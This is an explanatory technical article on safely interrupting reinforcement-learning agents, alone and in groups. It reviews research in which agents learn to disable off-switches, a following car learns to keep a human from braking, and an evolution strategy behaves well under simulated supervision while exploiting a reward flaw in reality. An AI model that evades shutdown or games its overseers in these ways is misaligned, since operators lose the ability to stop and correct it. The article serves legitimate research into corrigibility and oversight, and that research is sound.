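# Safely interrupting agents that act together but cannot communicate

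## What it means to interrupt one agent among several

An operator interrupts an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, by making it follow a fixed fallback behaviour instead of its own choice. A car might brake, for example, and a drone might hover. An agent that learns from experience also learns from its interruptions, and can come to avoid or provoke them. When several learning agents share a road or a warehouse floor, the operator may stop one while the others carry on. The others also adapt to the stops, often without being able to communicate about what has happened.

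Most of the theory concerns agents that learn by reinforcement, so it helps to know how such an agent arrives at its behaviour.

### Learning from reward

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes a state $s$ (such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars), takes an action $a$, and receives a numerical reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. The designer wants a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$.

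Simple learners keep a table. The entry $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's current estimate of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. Q-learning, one of the oldest algorithms of this kind, revises one entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the new evidence moves the old estimate. The bracket contains that evidence, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state, according to the current table.

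An agent that always took its best-rated action might never find a better one. To avoid this, the agent usually acts at random with a small probability, the exploration rate $\varepsilon$, and takes the best-rated action otherwise. The standard proofs that the table converges to the right values assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, even as $\varepsilon$ falls towards zero.

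Sarsa is similar to Q-learning, but it replaces the maximum in the bracket with $Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent takes next. Without interruptions, both algorithms eventually learn the same policy under the usual conditions.

### The interruption scheme

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) formalized the problem. It begins with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half of the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. A trip outside then earns 0.5 on average, which gives a robot that takes the shutdowns into account a reason to stay in and sort boxes. The designer set the rewards correctly, but the human interventions unintentionally changed the task.

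Their remedy leaves the agent's observations and rewards alone and changes its behaviour for a while, so that from the learner's side it looks as if the agent had itself decided to brake. The scheme has three parts. A trigger $I(s)$ determines whether the situation calls for a stop, for instance because the robot is at the edge of a cliff or because the operator has sent a signal. The interruption policy $\pi^{INT}$ is the fallback behaviour. The response probability $\theta$ is the chance that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button. Together they turn any policy $\pi$ into an interruptible one:

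$$INT_\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta\, I(s)\, \pi^{INT}(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta\, I(s))\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

The button is made to fail some of the time so that the robot can explore. If the override turned the robot back from the cliff edge every time, the robot would never try the other actions available there, and its estimates for them would stay wrong. So $\theta$, the probability that a press works, starts below 1 and rises towards it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is enough to let the exploration rate $\varepsilon$ fall as $c/\log t$ while $\theta$ rises as $1 - c'/\log t$, where $t$ counts the steps and $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. This rise is slow. With $c' = 1$ and natural logarithms, about one press in fourteen still fails after a million steps. A smaller $c'$ makes failures rarer, but they left open whether $\theta$ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

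### When a single learner is safely interruptible

Suppose an operator occasionally interrupts an agent as it learns. At any point, we can ask how well the agent's current policy would do from then on if nobody interrupted it again. Orseau and Armstrong call the agent safely interruptible if the shortfall from the best possible policy shrinks to zero over time for every trigger and every interruption policy, given some suitable schedule of $\theta$ rising to 1. A weaker version requires only that the average shortfall shrink to zero. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, with which Armstrong was affiliated, said that an agent should act as though it will never be interrupted again, however often it has been interrupted before.

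A two-state example shows why this differs from maximizing reward. In state 1, the agent can take action $b$, which gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves it in state 1, or action $a$, which gives a reward of 1 and moves it to state 2. In state 2, action $a$ again gives a reward of 1, but here the operator may interrupt and force action $b$, which gives no reward. The discount factor is 0.5.

Without interruptions, taking $a$ every time is worth 2. With interruptions, the agent gets 1 for its first action. It gets the next reward, discounted to 0.5, only if the override fails, so that reward contributes $0.5(1-\theta)$ on average. Later rewards add at most $0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 0.5$. The total is therefore at most $2 - \theta/2$, which is 1.75 when $\theta$ is 0.5 and approaches 1.5 as $\theta$ approaches 1. An agent that stays in state 1 and repeats $b$ collects $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$ and is never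 interrupted, because interruptions happen only in state 2.

So an agent that counts interruptions takes $b$. It calculates correctly and, as a result, avoids the one place where its operator can stop it. The calculation doesn't require any notion of a button or an operator. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) makes the same point about a kill switch that ends a trial early. An exploring agent may lock a door or disable the operator, find that the trial lasts longer and brings more reward, and repeat the action.

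Q-learning avoids this problem. Its entry for $a$ in state 1 settles at $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$, because the update uses the value of the best action in state 2, not the forced one. The entry for $b$ settles at $0.9 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.9$, so $a$ stays ahead whatever the value of $\theta$. The forced actions affect the table only by providing accurate information about the reward for $b$ in state 2, which does no harm. Sarsa instead uses the action that was actually taken next. As $\theta$ nears 1, that action is nearly always the forced one, so the entry for $a$ in state 1 falls to 1.5 or below, and $b$ ranks higher at 1.8. A small change to the update fixes this by replacing the executed action with one drawn from the agent's own policy as it would have been without the override. Orseau and Armstrong call the result Safe Sarsa and prove that it is safely interruptible under the same conditions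 as Q-learning, namely a finite world in which every state is reachable from every other, and enough exploration.

The difference depends on which next action the update uses. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that it is not explained by the textbook division between off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, and on-policy ones such as Sarsa. A repaired Sarsa of the same kind is still on-policy, but it converges to the same table as Q-learning.

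Experiments on small grids support this. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a corridor in which one cell has a 50% chance of halting the agent until the episode ends. The agent can disable the halting by taking a detour over a button. A2C, an on-policy algorithm that uses a neural network instead of a table, learned to take the detour. Rainbow, an extended version of Q-learning, did not. This result depended on a change Leike and colleagues made to their code so that Rainbow updated on the action executed during an interruption instead of the one it had proposed, a detail a designer could easily get wrong. In the same test, Langlois and Everitt found that ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the off-switch, as did an evolution strategy, which searches among whole policies by their total reward. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa did not. The evolution strategy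 is therefore unsafe without modification, and Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safe.

This immunity has a drawback, because an algorithm that ignores changes to its own actions also ignores the changes that amount to damage, unless the designer arranges for it to treat some of them as part of the world. Langlois and Everitt also placed a bottle of whisky on the agent's path, which gave a small reward but then made many of the agent's moves random for a while. The two algorithms that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that disabled the switch avoided it.

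### Adam and Bob

The discussion so far concerns one learner. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) consider two self-driving cars on an endless road too narrow for overtaking. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the car behind. Each car earns reward for reaching its destination quickly and loses some for being too close to the vehicle ahead. If no one interrupts them, both cars learn to drive fast with a wide gap between them.

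Adam now occasionally takes over and brakes. Bob never touches his controls. Every time Adam brakes, both cars lose time. But Adam does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car learns to estimate a higher total reward for a short gap, which carries a small penalty but coincides with fewer slowdowns. It moves closer, and Adam stops braking. Then it snows, and Adam's car is going too fast for the next bend. He cannot slow it down without being hit from behind.

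Adam's override works throughout, but Bob's car, which is behind his, keeps him from using it. In the interruption scheme, the trigger for Bob's car is always 0, and the trigger for Adam's is 1 only when his car is going fast and Bob's is not too close. Bob's car controls the gap, so it can keep Adam's trigger at 0 by staying close. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the cars as manipulating Adam, though this requires no intention, only a table of learned values that reflects the pattern of his braking.

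The example is a thought experiment, and its outcome depends on the numbers. If the penalty for following closely outweighed the time lost to Adam's braking, the rear car would keep its distance. But to set the penalty that high, the designer would have to know in advance how often passengers will brake, and people want an override for situations that nobody modelled. The rear car can also learn to drive too slowly. EPFL, the Swiss university behind the study, published an article called *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence?*, in which Hadrien Hendrikx, one of the researchers, describes a rear car that adapts to each bout of braking until it follows too closely or drives too slowly. The original paper adds a malicious Adam, who brakes in a chosen pattern to teach Bob's car something dangerous.

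One might expect the trouble to go away if both cars used Q-learning, which is safely interruptible. It does not. Q-learning protects a learner against distortion from its own overrides, and Bob's car has none. Adam's overrides reach Bob's car as changes in its reward and its next state, and these are the quantities that the single-agent proof takes to be independent of $\theta$. Write $u$ for the front car's action, $v$ for the rear car's, and $T$ for the way the road responds to both. The rear car then faces

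$$P(s' \mid s, v) = \sum_{u} INT_\theta(\pi_{Adam})(u \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, u, v)$$

where $\pi_{Adam}$ is the policy of Adam's car. The response probability sits inside the sum. As far as Bob's car can tell, Adam's braking is a property of the road, and a good learner learns the properties of the road. The front car's own policy changes as well while it learns, so the rear car's surroundings would keep shifting even without Adam.

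The definition fails along with the proof because it compares a learner with the best possible policy. In a group, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and the common learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore replace the definition with dynamic safe interruptibility, which requires that interruptions neither prevent full exploration nor change what the agents learn from a given state and action.

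### What an agent can see of the others

Whether a group can meet such a requirement depends on what each agent observes, which "no communication" does not fully specify. In the model of El Mhamdi and colleagues, every agent always observes the state of the whole system, so Bob's car can detect where Adam's car is. The variants differ in what information the agents have about one another's actions.

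A joint action learner observes what every agent did after each step and keeps a table entry for each combination of actions. Bob's car would hold one value for closing the gap while Adam's car in front brakes, and another for closing the gap while Adam's car cruises. It would observe that Adam's car had braked, but not whether Adam or the car's own policy had chosen to brake. The table grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have over a million combinations in every state.

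An independent learner sees only its own actions and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. In the same group of ten, it needs four entries per state. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that many practical systems work this way, because training takes less computation or because the agents cannot observe one another's actions. Such a learner treats an unexplained slowdown ahead as randomness in its surroundings.

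The independent learner with an interruption flag falls between these. The flag is a one-bit signal that reaches every agent after each step and indicates whether any agent was interrupted during it. It doesn't identify the interrupted agent or its fallback behaviour. El Mhamdi and colleagues consider the assumption realistic because the environment already sends agents a reward and a new state at every step, and can send the flag the same way. That is reasonable for a simulation or a centrally run fleet. On a public road, somebody would have to build the channel, and "no communication" would then mean only that the agents send nothing to each other. Because the flag arrives at the end of the step, an agent can use it to keep a misleading update out of its table, but Bob's car can't use it to avoid the car braking in front of it.

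### Three demands in the word "safe"

In the technical sense, "safely interruptible" means that interruptions should not affect what the agent learns about its task. It does not mean that the interruption itself is safe. Orseau and Armstrong's definition has to hold for every interruption policy, including dangerous ones, so a car that stops dead in the fast lane when interrupted can still satisfy it.

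People who write rules for machines usually take safe interruption to mean that everyone stays safe while the machine stops. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act describes a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". It adds that it can be unclear whether software agents that act through other systems have reached such a state, because those systems may still carry out instructions the agents issued before the stop. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for reliable tracking of all the work an agent has delegated, so that an overseer can stop that work too, and for procedures to resume safely if the stop turns out to have been unwarranted.

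Resuming after an interruption can also be dangerous. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulates a drone flying among moving traffic under a policy with a memory that summarises its past observations. During an override, the memory keeps updating, but on observations from manoeuvres the policy did not choose. The risk of collision rose after the policy regained control. The best of three memory designs that account for the interruption cut collisions after interruptions by 74% compared with the standard design. The test used one drone in a simplified, two-dimensional airspace, so the figure may not hold in real traffic. The interruptions came in deployment, after training, so a guarantee about what the agent learns would not have prevented these collisions.

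The remaining requirement is that no agent obstructs the stop. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this in its definition of interruptibility, under which operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. It advises developers to build the override outside the agent's own reasoning loop. That is sensible for an agent's own switch, but it would not have helped Adam, because Bob's car only had to follow too closely and never went near Adam's switch.

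Undistorted learning would remove the incentive that drew Bob's car forward, but an agent can have other reasons to obstruct a stop. For example, it may do better at its ordinary task while its neighbour keeps running. In the off-switch game, a small model of whether a robot will leave its own switch usable, the robot's choice depends on its incentives and not on how it learns. MIRI describes safe interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one part of corrigibility, the property of an agent that lets its operators stop or correct it. That part is indifference to one's own interruptions, and an agent can have it in full and still obstruct the interruption of another agent.

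## Defining a safe interruption for a group that learns

Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares an interrupted learner with the best possible policy, which may not exist for a group of learners.

### Why the single-agent definition does not carry over

Suppose two robots meet head-on in a narrow aisle, and each can keep to its right or its left. Each earns 1 if both keep right or both keep left, and 0 if they block each other. Keeping right is the best policy only if the other robot also keeps right, so a robot's "best possible policy" is undefined until the other robot's policy is specified.

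A Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone, would not work well as an alternative target. The aisle example has two obvious equilibria, so the target would be ambiguous, and in other tasks the usual learners never settle at an equilibrium. Suppose a sweeping robot earns 1 when it is in the same aisle as a forklift, and the forklift earns 1 when it has its aisle to itself. With two aisles, one machine always earns 0 and would have earned 1 in the other aisle. The only equilibrium has both machines choosing aisles at random with equal probability. But a learner whose exploration fades ends up taking its best-rated action nearly every time, so at almost every step one machine could gain the full reward by switching aisles.

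Orseau and Armstrong require that shortfall to vanish, but here it persists even if nobody ever interrupts the agents. This group would therefore fail their definition for a reason unrelated to interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this problem by defining dynamic safe interruptibility in terms of what an agent learns from a single step, rather than by comparison with an ideal end state.

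### The two conditions

In their model, $m$ agents observe the state $s_t$ and act simultaneously. Their actions form the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_m)$, and $A$ is the set of all possible joint actions. Each agent then receives its own reward and the next state. Agent $i$ keeps a table $Q^{(i)}$ with one entry for each pair of a state and an element of a set $A^{(i)}$, which is $A$ for a joint action learner and the set of the agent's own actions for an independent learner.

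Dynamic safe interruptibility has to hold for every trigger and every interruption policy. It consists of an exploration condition and an update condition. The exploration condition requires some schedule of response probabilities that rises to 1 and still lets every joint action recur in every state without end:

$$\exists\,\theta:\quad \theta_t \to 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \forall s \in S,\ \forall a \in A,\ \forall T > 0,\ \exists\, t > T:\ s_t = s,\ a_t = a$$

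The update condition applies to every agent $i$, every step $t$, every state $s_t$, every recorded action $a_t \in A^{(i)}$ and every possible table $Q$:

$$P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} = Q \,\big|\, Q^{(1)}_t, \dots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t, \theta\big) = P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} = Q \,\big|\, Q^{(1)}_t, \dots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t\big)$$

The condition holds if an observer who knows every agent's table, the state, and the action that agent $i$ recorded could not predict agent $i$'s next table any better by also learning the value of $\theta$. Since nobody can interrupt the group when $\theta = 0$, agent $i$ must update its table after a given step in the same way as it would if the group could not be interrupted.

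A fixed point is a set of tables that the average update leaves unchanged. If no update depends on $\theta$, the fixed points don't either, so the tables cannot settle in a configuration that would have been impossible without interruptions.

Dynamic safe interruptibility, as defined by El Mhamdi and colleagues, neither implies Orseau and Armstrong's earlier definition nor follows from it. Two artificial learners show this. The first explores at random and never changes its table. It trivially satisfies both conditions of the new definition, but it fails the old one because it never learns a good policy. The second uses Q-learning with a learning rate that is slightly higher when $\theta$ is higher. It converges to the right values and satisfies the old definition, but it fails the new one because the size of each update depends on $\theta$. A designer who has established dynamic safe interruptibility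 therefore has to show separately that the group learns its task.

### Neutral learning rules

The update condition refers to the behaviour of a whole group, which is hard to check directly. El Mhamdi and colleagues give a property that a designer can read off the algorithm. Write the update as $Q^{(i)}_{t+1} = F(e_t, Q^{(i)}_t)$, where $e_t$ is the experience the agent records at step $t$. The learning rule is neutral if

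- $F$ does not depend on $\theta$, and
- $e_t$ is independent of $\theta$ once the state, the joint action and the current tables are given.

Q-learning passes this test because its formula contains no $\theta$ and an override can't affect the experience in any other way than through the state and the joint action. The experience consists of these two together with the reward and the next state, which the environment produces from them.

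Sarsa fails because its experience also includes the action taken at the next step, and the operator may have forced that action. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) measures the distortion by comparing the update under one policy with the update under another. For Q-learning the difference is zero. For Sarsa it comes entirely from the next action:

$$\alpha\gamma\,\big[\,Q(s', a') - Q(s', a'_{INT})\,\big]$$

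Here $a'$ is the action the agent's own policy would have taken and $a'_{INT}$ is the forced one. If the designer adds this amount to each update as a correction, Sarsa learns as though the agent had followed its own policy. Safe Sarsa, which is neutral, gets the same effect by drawing the next action from the uninterrupted policy. This repair needs more information in a group than it did for one robot, because a joint action learner needs a next action for every agent and so would have to know what the others would have done without their overrides. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the draw only for an agent's own policy.

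Without the repair, Sarsa can also fail to converge. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which a supervisor replaces an action only when the policy chooses it with certainty. They show that no policy is then greedy with respect to its own table of action values, so Sarsa has nothing to converge to.

The drawback of neutrality is that the learner keeps acting as if the interruptions would stop. In another experiment by Langlois and Everitt, a single agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Completing the task properly earned a reward of 0 in simulation or 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earned 1 or 3. Before any real attempt, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy and, if it exploited the flaw, forced the agent to abort at a reward of −3. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa chose the real task, tried to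 exploit the flaw, and were caught. An evolution strategy learned to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which earned it the highest reward. Langlois and Everitt consider the low-scoring agents arguably preferable, because they leave the flaw where the supervisor can see it.

### Joint action learners meet the definition

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that joint action learners with a neutral rule satisfy dynamic safe interruptibility, provided their exploration rate $\varepsilon$ is compatible with interruptions. The rate is compatible if it falls to 0 and the group still explores fully under some interruption probability $\theta$ that rises to 1. The theorem therefore assumes the exploration condition, and its proof only has to establish the update condition.

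Fix the tables of all agents, written $\tilde{Q}_t$, the state $x$ and the joint action $a$. Agent $i$ will now revise its entry for $(x, a)$. The new value depends on the reward $r$ and the next state $y$, so add up the possibilities:

$$P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}(x,a) = q \mid \tilde{Q}_t, x, a, \theta\big) = \sum_{r,\,y} P\big(F = q \mid \tilde{Q}_t, x, a, r, y, \theta\big)\; P\big(r, y \mid \tilde{Q}_t, x, a, \theta\big)$$

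The left-hand factor is the chance that the rule produces the value $q$, given all its inputs. A neutral rule does not use $\theta$, so this factor does not depend on $\theta$.

The right-hand factor is the chance that the environment returns $r$ and $y$. An override can change which joint action the agents carry out, but here that action is already fixed at $a$. The road responds to braking in the same way whether Adam or his car's own policy applied the brakes. So this factor does not depend on $\theta$ either, and therefore nothing on the right-hand side does.

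The agent changes only one table entry per step and copies the others. The result for that entry therefore holds for the whole table, and the update condition follows.

Only the right-hand factor requires each agent to observe all the actions. An agent that saw only its own action would have to average over the others' actions. Their overrides would affect that average, so the factor would depend on $\theta$ again, as happened with the rear car on the narrow road. The theorem therefore does not extend to independent learners.

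Bob's car avoids this if it is a joint action learner. If Adam starts to brake ten times as often, Bob's car updates its entries for "Adam's car brakes" ten times as often. The rewards and next states used in each update still come from the same distribution as before, and the entries for "Adam's car cruises" receive no misleading data.

The single-agent case is a corollary, since one agent's own action is the joint action. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that, among joint action learners, the system has the property if each agent has it. This also depends on assuming that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable from every other, that rewards are bounded, and that the agents cannot agree on a strategy, since otherwise they could act as one centralized system.

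### How much a group has to explore

The theorem assumes adequate exploration, but overrides can prevent it. Langlois and Everitt note that an agent that picks random actions with probability $\varepsilon$ may still fail to explore if a supervisor can replace those actions. Adequate exploration therefore depends on how often the agents carry out an action, which in a group means how often they carry out each combination of actions.

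Take the worst case, in which an operator presses every agent's button at every step. An agent acts on its own with probability $1-\theta$, and if it does, it explores with probability $\varepsilon$. Now pick a joint action in which every agent's part is one that neither its interruption policy nor its best-rated choice would produce. The group carries it out only if all $m$ agents escape their overrides, all explore, and all happen to draw the right action. If the agents' draws are independent, the probability on the $n$-th visit to a state is

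$$p_n = \frac{1}{|A|}\,\big[\varepsilon_n\,(1-\theta_n)\big]^m$$

where $|A|$ is the number of joint actions. If the $p_n$ add up to infinity, the group will try this joint action infinitely often, and if they add up to a finite number, it will eventually stop trying it. This is the Borel–Cantelli lemma, in an extended form that Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, supply for steps that depend on one another.

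Theorem 1 of El Mhamdi and colleagues offers two schedules. One uses the number of visits $n$ to each state, and sets $\varepsilon_n = c/\sqrt[m]{n}$ and $\theta_n = 1 - c'/\sqrt[m]{n}$, with constants $c$ and $c'$ between 0 and 1. The appendix evaluates the resulting probability as a multiple of $1/n$, whose sum is infinite. That is a slip. Raising $\varepsilon_n$ to the power $m$ gives $c^m/n$, raising $1-\theta_n$ to the power $m$ gives another factor of $c'^m/n$, and so

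$$p_n = \frac{(cc')^m}{|A|\,n^2}$$

The sum of $1/n^2$ is finite ($\pi^2/6$), so the exploration condition fails in the worst case with this pair of schedules. The conference version of El Mhamdi and colleagues' paper has the same root.

An example with one agent shows the failure. The agent has two actions, and both constants are 1. The operator always presses the button, and both the interruption policy and the agent's table favour the same action. The agent tries the other action on visit $n$ with probability $1/(2n^2)$, so the expected number of tries over an endless run is $\pi^2/12$, or about 0.82. The chance that the agent never tries it is about 36%. If the other action is better, the agent may never find out.

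A $2m$-th root repairs the schedule:

$$\varepsilon_n = \frac{c}{n^{1/(2m)}}, \qquad \theta_n = 1 - \frac{c'}{n^{1/(2m)}}, \qquad p_n = \frac{(cc')^m}{|A|\,n}$$

The sum of $1/n$ is infinite, as required. With $m = 1$ the formula gives the square root that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient for a single agent. (In their paper, $m$ stands for the number of actions, so the formulas need care when read side by side.)

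The correction matters to anyone who relies on the buttons during training, because it makes them unreliable for longer. With $c' = 1$, these are the shares of presses that still fail on the millionth visit to a state:

| Number of agents | $m$-th root, as printed | $2m$-th root, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% |

For ten agents, the failure rate under the corrected schedule would fall to 1% only after $10^{40}$ visits. A smaller $c'$ lowers these figures but also makes joint exploration rarer by the factor $c'^m$.

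The first part of Theorem 1 still holds, although the theorem's example of $\theta$ does not work. This part claims that the exploration rate $c/\sqrt[m]{n}$ is compatible with interruptions, which requires only that some suitable $\theta$ exists. One suitable choice is to have $1-\theta_n$ fall as $(\log n)^{-1/m}$, because $p_n$ is then a multiple of $1/(n \log n)$, whose sum is still infinite.

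Because the sum depends only on the product of $\varepsilon$ and $1-\theta$, a designer can also make the button more reliable if the agent explores more. For a single agent, $\varepsilon_n = c/\log n$ allows $1-\theta_n = c'/n$. This partly answers Orseau and Armstrong's open question about whether $\theta$ can rise faster. With constants of 1, by the millionth visit the button fails about once in a million presses and the agent explores on 7% of its uninterrupted steps. The button cannot become reliable much faster than this, because if the operator always interrupts an agent in some state, the agent can explore there only when the button fails.

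The theorem's other schedule, the logarithmic one from the single-agent case, also works for groups: $\varepsilon_t = c/\log t$ and $\theta_t = 1 - c'/\log t$. Let $M$ be large enough that, from any state, some joint policy reaches any other state within $M$ steps on average. By Markov's inequality, that policy reaches the state within $2M$ steps with probability at least $1/2$. The group can follow it by chance if, for $2M$ consecutive steps, every agent avoids being overridden, explores, and draws the right action. One more such step produces the joint action in question. Each step contributes a factor of order $(\log t)^{-2m}$, so the whole sequence has probability at least a constant times $(\log t)^{-m(4M+2)}$. Any fixed power of $\log t$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the sum of these probabilities over $t$ is infinite for every group size.

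Even when the sum is infinite, the guarantee can be useless in practice. With the logarithmic schedule and constants of 1, the chance that two agents both explore without interruption at the millionth step is about 1 in 36,000. For ten agents it is about 1 in $6 \times 10^{22}$, so no training run will last long enough for the guarantee to matter.

El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that the schedules are slow but say faster ones may work in practice, because operators rarely try to interrupt every agent at every step. The formula for $p_n$ supports this. If in every state there is some fixed chance that nobody presses any button, the agents can explore at those moments, and $\theta$ can equal 1 from the beginning. The difficulty arises only in states where the operator always intervenes, such as the edge of a cliff. There, the exploration condition requires all the agents whose buttons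 are pressed to repeatedly ignore them and move at random at the same step, so it seems wise to meet that condition in a simulator.

### What the definition leaves open

The update condition constrains what an agent learns from a given step, but interruptions change how often each kind of step occurs, which the condition does not limit. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that when several equilibria exist, interruptions can push the group towards one of them.

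Suppose the two robots in the aisle are joint action learners with tables that start at 0, a learning rate of 0.1, and no weight on future rewards. The fallback behaviour is to pull over to the right, and the operator uses it often in early training. After 20 meetings in which both kept right, the entry for right is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 0.88. After three meetings in which both kept left, the entry for left is 0.27. Both robots now prefer to keep right, so they do so more often, and the entry for right stays ahead. If the fallback had been to pull over to the left, they would probably have settled on left. The operator's choice of fallback decided which side the robots drive on, even though every update was neutral.

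The tip is harmless here because the two sides are equally good. If keeping right had been worth only 0.9, the entry for left would have overtaken the entry for right after 22 updates, and the group would eventually have made those updates if it kept exploring. A group that stops training early might not make that many.

The frequency of steps matters more if a neural network replaces the table, because updating the estimate for one state then also changes the estimates for others. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that the network may overfit the states that interruptions push the agents into. They suggest training more often on experience from periods when nobody had interrupted the agents for a long time, but did not test this.

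A larger gap is how agents choose their actions once they have learned the values. A joint action learner knows the value of each combination of actions, but it controls only its own action. In a cooperative task with a single best combination, each agent can play its part of that combination. Otherwise, it needs to predict what the others will do, and an agent that learns to predict this by watching them reintroduces the dependence on $\theta$.

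Suppose Bob's car has accurately learned that a long gap is worth 1 if Adam's car cruises and 0 if it brakes, and that a short gap is worth 0.8 if Adam's car cruises and −10 if it brakes. Bob's car has also observed that Adam's car brakes 30% of the time when the gap is long and never when the gap is short. It therefore expects 0.7 from a long gap and 0.8 from a short one, so it moves closer. Without Adam's interruptions, it would have expected 1 from the long gap and stayed back. Bob's car therefore ends up where Adam cannot brake, even though its learned values fully meet the definition.

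El Mhamdi and colleagues recognize the problem and propose extending the definition so that every quantity on which an agent's choices depend must satisfy the update condition. The counts of Adam's braking would not satisfy it. As an alternative to prediction, they recommend minimax, in which an agent picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. For Bob's car, the worst outcome is 0 with a long gap and −10 with a short one, so it keeps its distance however often Adam brakes. The agent can work this out from its own table of joint actions. Nash-Q, another neutral rule they mention, updates towards an equilibrium and requires each agent to know the tables of all the others, which would be hard to obtain without communication. The drawback of minimax is that it prepares an agent for the worst its neighbours could do, even if they never do it, so a car using it might hardly move on a busy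 road.

The definition also assumes that every agent perceives the state correctly. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) drops this assumption and lets an adversary interfere with what the agent perceives. It shows that a designer must then trade off the agent's probability of following the optimal policy in the limit against its probability of escaping a dangerous situation the adversary has created.

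## What goes wrong when agents see only their own actions

An independent learner records each reward under its own action alone, so its estimates also depend on what the other agents happened to be doing. A textbook, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives a formula for what independent Q-learning estimates. With a single state and no weight on future rewards, it reduces to

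$$Q(u) = \sum_{v} \hat{P}(v \mid u)\; r(u, v)$$

where $u$ is the agent's own action, $v$ is what the others did, and $\hat{P}(v \mid u)$ is how often they did it during training when the agent played $u$. Overrides change these frequencies and therefore the estimates.

### The matching game

Theorem 3 of El Mhamdi and colleagues states that independent Q-learners don't satisfy dynamic safe interruptibility, even with a neutral learning rule and adequate exploration. The proof uses a game in which two agents, $a$ and $b$, simultaneously choose 0 or 1. Each earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The game has one state, so each agent's table has two entries, and the discount factor is 0. The operator presses both buttons at every step. The fallback action is 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$.

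Suppose that $b$'s table currently favours 1 and that $a$ has just played 0. Agent $a$ earns the reward only if $b$ played 0, which requires $b$'s override to fail, $b$ to explore, and its random draw to land on 0:

$$P(r = 1 \mid a \text{ plays } 0) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1 - \theta)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 0.05 when $\theta = 0$ and 0.005 when $\theta = 0.9$. A reward of 1 raises $a$'s entry for 0 and a reward of 0 lowers it, so the distribution of $a$'s next table depends on $\theta$, which violates the update condition.

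The distortion is harmless at that step, because $a$ would rate 0 below 1 with or without the overrides. It becomes a problem if the operator keeps pressing while $\theta$ is above one half. Agent $a$ then mostly meets a partner that plays 1 and learns to prefer 1, while agent $b$ mostly meets a partner that plays 0 and learns to prefer 0. Whenever both buttons fail, the agents act on these preferences and usually mismatch. In 1998, Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier found that learners in simple games like this one end up playing an equilibrium even if the values in their tables never converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that interruptions remove even this weak guarantee.

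### A harm that outlasts the interruptions

Theorem 3 shows that a condition fails, but it doesn't show that any bad effect remains after the operator stops interrupting the agents. In a variant of the game, a bad effect does remain. The calculation for this variant is an illustration and does not come from El Mhamdi and colleagues' paper.

Matching on 0 still gives a reward of 1, but matching on 1 now gives only 0.8. Both agents have settled on 0 and explore on 10% of steps, so each plays 0 on 95% of steps. The operator then starts to interrupt $b$ alone, forcing it to play 1 with probability $\theta = 0.6$. Agent $b$ therefore plays 0 on only $0.4 \times 0.95 = 38\%$ of steps. The expected reward for $a$ is now 0.38 if it plays 0 and $0.62 \times 0.8$, or about 0.50, if it plays 1, so $a$ switches to 1. The table shows the values that the entries approach at each stage.

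| Stage | $a$'s value of 0 | $a$'s value of 1 | $b$'s value of 0 | $b$'s value of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the interruptions | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
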